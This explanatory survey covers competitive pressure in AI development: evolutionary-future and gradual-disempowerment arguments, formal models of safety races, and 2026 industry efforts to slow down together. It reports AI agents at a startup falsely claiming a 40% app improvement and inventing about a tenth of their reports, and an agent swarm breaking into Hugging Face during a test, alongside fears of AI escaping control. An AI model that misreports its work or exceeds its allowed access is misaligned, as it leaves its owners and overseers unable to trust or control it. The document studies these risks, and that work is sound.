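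The two views lead to different priorities. Christiano wanted to work first on making one AI reliably serve one user, because he expected failures there to account for most of the cost of keeping control. Shulman added that such AIs could later do much of the technical work on cooperation. Critch thought that companies already had strong reasons to make AI do what they wanted, so another researcher would do more good by studying how companies and countries could bargain and govern AI together. He wasn't asking current alignment researchers to stop.

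Christiano is more convincing about the story's ending, since it is hard to see how owners with obedient AIs would let themselves suffocate. But neither he nor Shulman disputes that competition could lead companies to deploy AIs that are not obedient enough. Shulman calls competition the main reason anyone would give such AIs the freedom to cause a catastrophe. On either view, it would therefore help to have an agreement to keep the board meetings, or AIs that needed fewer of them.

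### A future that almost no one would have chosen

Competition has changed human life against most people's wishes before. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. The definition excludes compromises that leave everyone a little dissatisfied and markets that a government sets up on purpose.

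Assadi's main example is the rise of agriculture. Farming produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farmers had larger populations and tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. The writer Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity. Like the production web, farming didn't depend on any particular group, since a band that refused to farm left the land to others.

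People today seem to have more choice. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and using more of it would probably make them more competitive. Assadi warns that this freedom may not last. Technology now changes so fast that conditions shift before competition can eliminate most uncompetitive practices, but it could eliminate more of them if progress slowed. People also have far more wealth than they need to survive, but population growth could eventually use up that surplus.

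Competition could also change what the agents want. Digital minds that can copy and modify themselves might evolve to work harder or to fear failure more. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, they might stop being conscious because consciousness didn't help them compete. Even if someone later stopped the competition, the minds left to choose the future would no longer want what their predecessors did.

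### Three ways to prevent it

Assadi names three conditions, any of which could prevent an evolutionary future. The first is a world government, which could ban practices that give a competitive advantage but that people don't want. It could form by agreement, perhaps through an ideology nobody now foresees, just as few people in the year 600 would have predicted that Islam would unite the Middle East and North Africa. It could also form by conquest after one country's economy took off. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%. Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to 95%, but if it grew as much relative to the rest of the world as Britain did, it would reach only about 75%.

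A world government would also have to last. One that collapsed after a million years would have ruled for only a small part of the time that the Earth can support life. A world government might be a tyranny and, like any bad singleton, it would have no rivals to overtake it.

The second condition is strong multilateral coordination, in which independent powers agree to hold back. In the 1970s, for example, the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots and moved along by one each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. They monitored and enforced these rules themselves.

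The boards in Critch's story would find this harder, because a board can't see how closely a rival supervises its AI as easily as a fisher can see a boat in the wrong place. Assadi thinks technology might help, for instance by letting a state prove one fact about its weapons without revealing anything else. States could also deposit large sums they would lose if they broke a treaty, or jointly build robots to enforce it.

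But a state might sabotage a machine it helped build. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write software that appeared to verify nuclear disarmament honestly but secretly cheated. The winning program could make an object with very little nuclear material pass as a warhead, so a state could get credit for dismantling weapons while keeping them. Some writers expect advanced AIs to cooperate almost perfectly by showing each other their code. Assadi answers that the code of a large neural network may be no easier to understand than a brain.

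Coordination would also become easier if people came to want the same things. They might learn that many of their political disagreements were about facts, or their moral views might converge as they thought more carefully. Greater wealth could also make them less eager to fight over what others have, but only if they continue to value each extra dollar less as they get richer.

The third condition is a strong defensive advantage, which would let a group ignore its competitors without losing what it has. Before ocean-going ships, the sea protected hunter-gatherers on remote islands in this way, possibly including the Andaman Islands, while farmers took over most of the good land on the continents. The distances between stars might one day do the same. But a defensive advantage wouldn't help a company in the production web, which can lose its customers without being attacked. A country that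 could feed and supply itself might be able to opt out, as long as its rivals didn't become strong enough to overrun it.

If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions fail, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

Assadi doesn't assign probabilities to these conditions. If each had a 50% chance of holding when the earlier ones had failed, the chance that all three would fail is 12.5%. For that to fall below 1%, each condition would need about a 78% chance of holding. The figure is a lower bound on the chance that the competition continues, because a world government could exist and still fail to stop it. It also assumes that humanity doesn't die out or lose control to AI first.

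The weak point in Assadi's argument is the assumption that nothing else could prevent an evolutionary future. None of the three conditions clearly holds across the world today, yet countries still keep practices they like that put them at a competitive disadvantage. Christiano's figures also suggest that competition may take a very long time to remove a preference that is only a slight disadvantage. The argument is therefore more convincing about the distant future than about the next few decades. Assadi thinks promoting coordination now may be more promising than promoting a world government, but suspects any effort would have only a small effect.

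### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends Critch's argument from companies to culture and the state. Companies need workers, states depend on citizens who work, and a culture that kept its people from working or surviving would die out. These dependencies have given people influence over all three. The paper argues that people would lose that influence if machines became the more competitive choice in almost every role, from labour and decision-making to art and companionship, even if no AI sought power or coordinated with others.

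The changes could reinforce one another. A state that no longer needed its citizens' work would have less reason to serve them, while a culture produced mostly by AI could persuade people that handing over more decisions was good. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) formally models the core of this argument. Its AI can only give advice, but the advice changes how much a person relies on it, and so how much influence it has later. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, points out that deferring to an AI isn't harmful in itself but becomes harmful if, for example, it distorts a person's view of reality or leads to value judgements that aren't really their own. If teams of people and AIs had this problem but still outcompeted people working alone, important work could drift away from human values.

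The most detailed objection is Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Davidson accepts that people would stop earning wages, but argues that a small fraction would still own the capital and could have AIs invest it for them. If AIs earned wages of their own, governments could tax them. People with money would also decide which culture to pay for. He thinks a few people would then hold most of the power, which is bad but would not disempower everyone.

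Davidson also could not see how the dozens of people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose control if their AIs told them the truth. Cooperation is easier for them because they are few and deal with one another repeatedly. He guesses that all humans being disempowered despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He also thinks people could respond later, when they would understand the problem better and have AI to help.

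Kulveit replied that owning something doesn't always mean controlling it. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but the king now has little say over it. AIs that served institutions could likewise leave the people in charge with only formal power. Property also depends on a state to protect it, and people who could no longer earn wages would have nothing to fall back on if they lost their savings. But the example of the king supports Kulveit's case less than it seems to, because English kings lost their power through open conflict rather than gradually, as another participant noted. Parliament fought one king and had him executed, and later overthrew another.

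When Davidson tried to make the best case for the paper, he found it more convincing than he had expected. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and hundreds of others adapting the leaders' products. In his scenario, people gain an advantage over one another by using slightly misaligned AIs, so they adopt beliefs that justify doing so. They stop caring about what happens in 20 years and choose AIs that play down the danger. The few who object have to use the same AIs to keep their share of the economy. The scenario depends on moderate misalignment persisting for years, which Davidson doubts because millions of AIs would be working to fix it.

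Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the paper includes only feedback that makes things worse. People who see themselves losing influence are likely to organise and resist, and others will organise against them. These conflicts could slow, reverse or redirect the change, and the expectation of powerful AI alone might start them. This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline but a weaker reason to expect a good outcome, because late resistance could lead to the civil war that deterred governments in Critch's story.

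### Companies with AI staff in 2026

Small companies run largely by AI agents already exist. The journalist Evan Ratliff set up a startup, HurumoAI, with an AI co-chief executive called Kyle and AI heads of sales, technology and human resources. According to *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026), the agents gave a human intern tasks and then forgot about them. One agent fired her by voicemail and later messaged her as if she still worked there. Another reported a 40% improvement in the app's performance, though nobody had worked on it. After Ratliff joked about a company retreat, the agents exchanged more than 150 messages planning it, until he shut them down. By May 2026 the app had some users, but the company had made no money.

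Other owners give AI a large role but keep people for some of the work. Mint's *AI isn't just another tech revolution* (2026) describes a café run by the startup Andon Labs, where an AI agent called Mona supervises hiring, scheduling and stock while human baristas make the coffee. The Florida entrepreneur Aaron Sneed runs a defence technology company with 15 AI agents, which hold meetings and criticise one another's proposals. The Indian broadcaster NDTV's *न सैलरी की चिंता, न छुट्टी का झंझट!* (2026) reports his estimate that they save him about 20 hours a week. He still consults a lawyer before making final legal decisions.

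None of these companies is part of anything like a production web. They deal with ordinary human customers and suppliers, and their owners can switch the agents off. HurumoAI's mistakes are also weak evidence about what better agents could do. Ratliff estimated that about 10% of what his agents told him was made up, so he had to keep checking their work. As agents become more reliable, each check will catch fewer mistakes but still take time, and owners with faster competitors will have more reason to stop checking.

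## Models of a race to build a dangerous technology

If skipping checks on AI agents risks a disaster for everyone, competing owners face the same temptation as the users of Hardin's unmanaged commons. Researchers use formal models of technology races to study how much danger rivals will accept in this position, and when they could slow down together.

### Cutting corners to finish first

The first well-known model of a race to build AI is *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). Each of several teams is given a random level of capability between 0 and µ, then chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner chose safety level s, the AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

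A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 in a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures the hostility between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster. µ measures how much skill matters. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, enough to make up for half of the largest possible gap in skill when µ is 2.

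Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, as could be the case early on, when nobody knows how hard the problem is. In equilibrium, all n teams choose the same safety level s and have the same chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth se to it, where e is the hostility between teams. It also runs an extra risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain of seε/µ equals the loss of ε/n when s = µ/(en), and teams take full precautions if µ is at least en. Below that threshold, more teams or more hostility mean less safety.

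The table gives the chance of disaster that follows from the model's formulas when µ is 2.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, hostility 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, hostility 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, hostility 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. If each team knows only its own, weak teams cut corners on safety but strong teams do not, because they expect to win anyway. A disaster is then most likely when every team is weak. If all capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races, in which a small cut in safety could decide who wins. As µ grows, the chance that all n teams are weak falls in proportion to 1/µⁿ, but the chance that the top two are close falls only in proportion to 1/µ.

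There are exceptions. When hostility is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know one another's capabilities than to know only their own. With two teams, hostility of 0.5 and µ of 0.5, the risk is 67% if capabilities are public and 78% if they are private. Adding teams can also reduce the risk slightly when capabilities are private and skill matters a lot, because a weak winner is less likely when more teams compete.

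Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge. They also consider keeping capabilities secret, but warn that secrecy could make trust harder to build.

### When luck decides the winner

In that model the team with the highest score always wins. Research is less predictable, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Two states compete to build a dangerous military technology. Each state's performance k is again its capability minus its safety, but state 1 now wins with probability

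e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where e is the base of natural logarithms and m measures how decisive a lead in performance is. When m is 0, the winner is a coin toss and cutting corners gains nothing. As m grows without limit, the model turns into the earlier one. When m is 6, a state that matches its rival in every way except for giving up a tenth of its precautions wins about 65% of the time.

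More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Decisiveness (m) also changes the effect of information. In the main simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues, which has high hostility, making capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them private only when m is above 6. Below that, it is safer, because some states learn that they are too far apart to gain from cutting corners, and this outweighs the danger from states that learn they are close. It is still at least as safe for states to know no capabilities, not even their own, as for each to know only its own.

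The race for the atomic bomb shows how decisiveness can change. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing key results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was possible. The United States spent heavily on the project. It later went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

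Another of their examples, the Cold War missile race, fits less well, because learning that the United States was far ahead doesn't seem to have slowed the race. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible information could have prevented the buildup. But by 1961 the Americans had learned that they were ahead, with 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 they had more than 1,000.

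Their model also covers races in which the loser's tests, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. Each state's own precautions then protect it less, so it takes fewer of them. This is another case of the free-rider problem, in which safety is the public good.

### Two firms that can change speed

The racers in these models choose their safety levels once and can't respond to rivals. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any time. The paper appeared in September 2026, when several AI company leaders publicly supported slowing down.

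Each firm chooses a speed between 0, which is a pause, and 1, which is full speed. Its capability is the total progress it has made. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster can strike only while the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, and it would end both firms' profits for good. The hazard is the chance per year that a disaster strikes. Pausing doesn't remove the hazard at once, because existing capabilities stay dangerous until the threshold catches up.

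Before a disaster, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profits at the rate

exp(αA − βB).

A year of full-speed work raises a firm's own profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow if they advance together.

In the simplest case the hazard has the same value λ however far the leader is above the threshold. Suppose both firms start exactly at the threshold. If they pace, meaning that they advance at speed g, they run no risk and their profits grow at g(α − β) a year. With a discount rate of r, each firm's future profits are worth

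1 / (r − g(α − β))

times its current annual profit. If they both race at full speed forever, profits grow at α − β, but the hazard acts like an addition to the discount rate, and the value is

1 / (r − (α − β) + λ).

Pacing is worth more than racing when the annual hazard λ is greater than (1 − g)(α − β). Suppose safety advances at half of full speed (g = 0.5), α − β is 0.1 and r is 0.15. Pacing is then worth 10 years of current profit. Racing is worth the same if the hazard is 5% a year, but only 6.7 years of current profit if it is 10%.

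This calculation compares what the firms get if they both pace with what they get if they both race. It doesn't show that either outcome is an equilibrium, since one firm might do better by switching while the other doesn't.

### Three regions

Fudenberg and Koh find the equilibria among strategies that depend only on the current capabilities and the safety threshold. With a constant hazard, there are three regions:

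- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium has firms that start level at the threshold pace forever.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The lower cut-off is the same as in the comparison of joint payoffs. A firm that races forever from a tie gets at least the payoff from joint racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival slows down, the racing firm earns higher profits, and the hazard is unchanged because the racing firm is in front. So when joint racing is worth more than joint pacing, either firm can gain by racing instead.

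The upper cut-off is higher because a firm loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down together with its rival. Suppose α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, which keeps the difference at 0.1. When both firms drop from full speed to half speed, each loses 15 percentage points of annual growth from its own work but regains 10 because its rival's slower progress hurts it less. The net loss of 5 points is worth accepting to avoid a hazard of 10%. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses the full 15 points and avoids the hazard only until the rival overtakes it.

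| Hazard per year | Value of pacing together | Value of racing together | Which is an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 14.3 | Racing |
| 6% | 10 | 9.1 | Both |
| 10% | 10 | 6.7 | Both |
| 20% | 10 | 4.0 | Pacing |

At a hazard of 6% or 10%, the firms are in much the same position as the ten agents who all had to pay for a good. Both firms would rather pace, but each will keep racing if it expects the other to. At 2%, both prefer to race, so they have nothing to coordinate on. Even at that hazard, a race that never stops is certain to end in disaster, after 50 years on average. The firms accept this because, in the model, they care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

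A similar pattern appears in a different game, from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Two players each commit to developing either safely or unsafely throughout. If an unsafe player's chance of losing everything is below about 51.5%, the only equilibrium is for both to develop unsafely. Above about 92%, the only equilibrium is for both to develop safely. Between those levels, both outcomes are equilibria. This wide middle range suggests that whether players can get stuck in a bad equilibrium doesn't depend on the exact form of the profits in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

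### What pacing asks of the leader

Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is ahead gives up its lead. The follower runs at full speed until it catches up, while the leader may race a little further before waiting. Once the two are level, they advance with the threshold. In one illustration, where the rival never stops racing, a leader that slows down gets 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit, against 0.3448 if it races from the start. Racing is therefore the better reply to such a rival, though only by a small margin.

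Even firms that follow the pacing strategy will race if safety is too far behind. In the example with a 10% hazard, suppose the firms are level but already above the threshold. To become safe, they would have to pause, forgo growth, and remain exposed to the hazard until the threshold caught up with them. Pausing is worthwhile only if it would last less than about 3.2 years; otherwise, both firms race. Delaying pacing can therefore make it impossible later, even though the firms' preferences haven't changed.

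Even firms that trust each other completely might cooperate in a dangerous race and share the profits. If strategies can depend on the whole history of play, there is sometimes an equilibrium in which the two firms take turns at risky development and both earn more than they would by pacing. The 10% example meets the conditions for this equilibrium.

### Why faster safety work may not end the race

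Faster safety research helps in this model by widening the range of hazards at which pacing is an equilibrium and narrowing the range at which racing is. With a constant hazard, it can remove the racing equilibrium, because both cut-offs shrink towards zero as g approaches 1. In the example with a 10% hazard, racing stops being an equilibrium once safety advances at more than two-thirds of full speed.

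But a constant hazard means that the full danger appears as soon as the leader crosses the threshold. It may be more realistic for the danger to start at zero and grow with the distance above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh show that the cut-offs then don't shrink to zero, so racing can remain an equilibrium however close g gets to 1. When safety moves almost as fast as the firms, racing gains them little extra growth, but it also adds little danger because the dangerous gap opens very slowly.

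Suppose the annual hazard rises by one percentage point for each year's worth of full-speed progress beyond the threshold, with the other numbers as before. When g is 0.5, racing is the only equilibrium. When g is close to 1, both pacing and racing are equilibria. Safety speed alone could eliminate the racing equilibrium only if the hazard rose by more than about 1.5 points for each year's worth of progress. Better safety research could therefore make a slowdown possible without solving the firms' problem of getting each other to slow down.

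### Hidden capabilities

So far each firm has seen its rival's progress immediately. In practice, AI companies use models internally before they release them, which Fudenberg and Koh represent by keeping each model hidden for a fixed time L before its developer deploys it. Pacing then depends on each firm's threat to race forever once it sees its rival depart from the speed of safety. Each firm advances at that speed as long as it sees its rival doing the same.

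A firm that cheats has L years before its rival can react. By then it has a lead of (1 − g)L, which lasts even if the rival races in response. The longer the delay, the more the firm earns before a disaster ends its profits. In the middle region, pacing holds only if the delay is short enough, and the closer the firms are to preferring a race, the shorter it must be. With the numbers used above, the longest delay is about 5.8 years if the hazard is 10% and one year if it is 6%. Below the lower cut-off, no amount of openness sustains pacing, and above the upper one, pacing is an equilibrium at any delay.

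Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator work inside the company. Their model probably understates the case for disclosure because it assumes that a hidden AI system creates no danger until it is deployed. A powerful internal system could cause a disaster before anyone outside the company knew it existed.

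This seems to contradict the finding in *Racing to the Precipice* that information is dangerous, but the rivals in that paper can do less with it. Teams that choose their safety level once can use information only to judge whether cutting corners will win the race. Firms that can respond to each other can also use it to reward restraint and punish cheating. Transparency is therefore most useful to rivals who already have some arrangement to slow down, and might do harm without one.

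### Waiting for the other to stop

Even with such an arrangement, more transparency isn't always better. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), considers two firms that advance at the same speed until they stop for good. A firm that has stopped keeps its profits, and the danger ends when both have stopped. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, the race ends by a definite point. At that point each firm would stop if its rival did, so either can end the race by stopping first.

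If news of a stop travels slowly, a firm has less reason to stop first, because its rival keeps pulling ahead and the danger continues until the rival finds out. When the news is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes. In one example, where racing would bring disaster after a year on average, this equilibrium exists only if the news takes more than 15 years on average to reach the rival.

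Distrust makes the speed of news matter much more. Suppose each firm suspects that the other may be the kind that never stops. The race can end if both firms stop on an agreed date, or if one stops first and the other follows. Faster news makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival will soon see it and stop too. But it also reduces what a firm loses by ignoring the agreed date and racing until it confirms that the other has stopped, and if both firms do this, neither stops.

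In the same example, suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. That can be enough to support a joint stop, because racing is so dangerous that stopping together is worth more than eight times as much. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years on average to arrive, stopping together on an agreed date is an equilibrium. If it takes between about 7 months and 2.3 years, racing is the only equilibrium, because each firm would rather wait and check whether its rival has stopped. If it takes less than about 7 months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore break an agreement to stop, even though a larger improvement would make the agreement unnecessary.

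The firms in this model can't resume after stopping. A real AI company could stop for a month, see whether its rivals followed, and start again if they didn't. This would make stopping first much less risky, so slightly better monitoring may do damage only when decisions are hard to reverse.

### More firms and more safety work

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* has only two firms, and neither can speed up safety. Gan (2026) uses a less restrictive model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, where each AI lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them, while finishing early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize.

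A lab should accept another month of delay if it reduces the danger by enough. For a single authority that sets the pace of every lab, enough is r, the monthly discount rate. For one of N racing labs it is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where κ measures how much an early finish helps to win the prize, and π is the prize's share of what the whole industry stands to gain. The first term is Nr because a lab counts only its own share of the danger it adds. The second is what it would lose to rivals by arriving later. With three labs and Gan's numbers, the hurdle is 0.25% a month for the authority and 8.3% for a racing lab.

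| | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Gan took the 75% from a published scenario and chose κ so that three labs would spend half of their computing power on capability research, so the figures are useful for comparing the rows, not as forecasts. Gan assumes that the industry's total danger at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each extra lab instead adds its own danger, each lab may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

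Restraint by one lab is also less useful when there are more labs. Gan finds that a single lab adopting the slow pace achieves much less than the same rule applied to everyone, because the other labs continue to add to the danger. The rivals may slow down somewhat, but if the prize is small compared with what each lab stands to keep anyway, a little restraint by one lab can make the others go faster.

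Compulsory safety work helps less than one might expect, because labs respond to the lower danger by racing harder. In the baseline, each lab spends 5% of its computing power on safety. If a regulator raised this to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, but the labs would put all their remaining computing power into capability research.

Publishing everything has the opposite effect. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each lab's research would bring the danger closer for the whole industry. The labs would then choose the same slow pace as under a common rule. Gan treats this as an ideal case, since real publications are late and incomplete, and foreign rivals can read them too. Publishing all findings also goes much further than disclosing how capable a model is, because that disclosure leaves the developer's lead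 intact.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion about the number of firms using a different mechanism. In their model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them, and every firm would be better off if none raced. Consolidation is one of the remedies they consider. A merger would reduce the pressure to race but would also concentrate power, a drawback these models leave out.

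### Races between states

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. But states, unlike firms, can care about their citizens' survival as well as profits, though they may also regard a rival's victory as a disaster in itself. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, greater hostility never makes states safer and often makes them less safe. A state that cares more about avoiding a disaster also takes more risk against a reckless rival than against a careful one.

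*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can each race or observe a moratorium. A state that races and wins has an 85% chance of avoiding catastrophe, while one that wins under the moratorium always avoids it. If the states are equally capable, and the payoffs are 1 for winning safely, 0.8 for losing safely and 0 for a catastrophe, each state gets 0.9 on average when both observe the moratorium. A state that broke the moratorium could expect at most 0.85, however much speed it gained, so neither has a reason to start racing.

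If both states are already racing, each gets only 0.765. But a state that stopped alone would do worse if its rival then had more than about a 73% chance of winning. In that case, a state would not start a race, but once both were racing, it would not stop alone.

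## AI developers try to slow down together, 2026

By the summer of 2026, the leading AI companies were in the position of states already in a race. Many of their senior people wanted to slow down, but said that no company could do so alone. From July, they tried to arrange a slowdown together.

### The July statement

On July 28, employees of the leading companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories that day and counted 1,134, of whom 267 were anonymous. On August 2, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported 1,324. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

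The signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control the results. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a slowdown, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

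John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Such common knowledge matters if the companies are in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm races only because it expects its rival to. But a company gives up almost nothing by signing, so one that meant to keep racing could sign too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters OpenAI had helped with the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

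### Amodei's essay and the replies

In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, a former employer, of "gambling with our lives" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree*, 2026). On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down.

Amodei gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). And during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. In 2023 he had seen little point in slowing down, because models were so weak that researchers couldn't learn much about these dangers from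 them. Now he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for safety research.

He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators about as much access as an employee has, so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law prevented this. Third, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian states.

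The second step depends heavily on the first, because an evaluator inside a company could notice that the company had broken a limit long before a product launch revealed it. But this helps only if the evaluator is free to tell rivals or a regulator.

Altman agreed that the industry should slow down and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was correct but the details needed work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

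Altman and Musk meant different things by slowing down. The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* quotes Altman as accepting slower progress than would otherwise be possible. OpenAI had begun to write "safety cases", explicit arguments that a training run will be safe, before runs that it expected to make a model much more capable. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding a model protects people from its misuse, but it doesn't stop companies from racing, and it makes it harder for them to see who is ahead.

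### What the companies did by themselves

OpenAI had already paused training of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, for just over two weeks. OpenAI's largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold in mid-September, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later said the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects to work on security, as Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports.

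Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The delay let Anthropic move staff to security work, who found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026). The company also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it got better at detecting misuse.

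Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) points out that a 14-day wait per model generation achieves little. If six more generations remain before AI escapes human control, the waits add 84 days. Amodei's goal was an extra year or two. Gaining one year would take 26 generations at 14 days each, or four to six at 60 to 90 days each. Even these figures overstate the delay, because Anthropic's staff and its older models continue their research during each wait.

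The evaluators have made more of a difference. In October, Anthropic gave employee-like access to staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic said it could require narrow redactions in METR's reports but could not veto them. In November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, the sort of fact rivals and regulators would need to know. OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other organisations. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes these arrangements but finds that both companies have given less access than they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

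Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI and Anthropic had also continued to release advanced models. A release shows little about the pace of research, since the company may have trained the model months earlier. The larger weakness of the pauses is that each company could end its own at any time, and its rivals did not have to pause too.

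### Two proposals on November 30

On November 30 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI published proposals within hours of each other. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit is the wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen. Amodei also wants US states to stay free to pass stricter rules, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they comply with the law.

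Altman and Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. The limits would rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they reasoned that even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of control if people could no longer understand it. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

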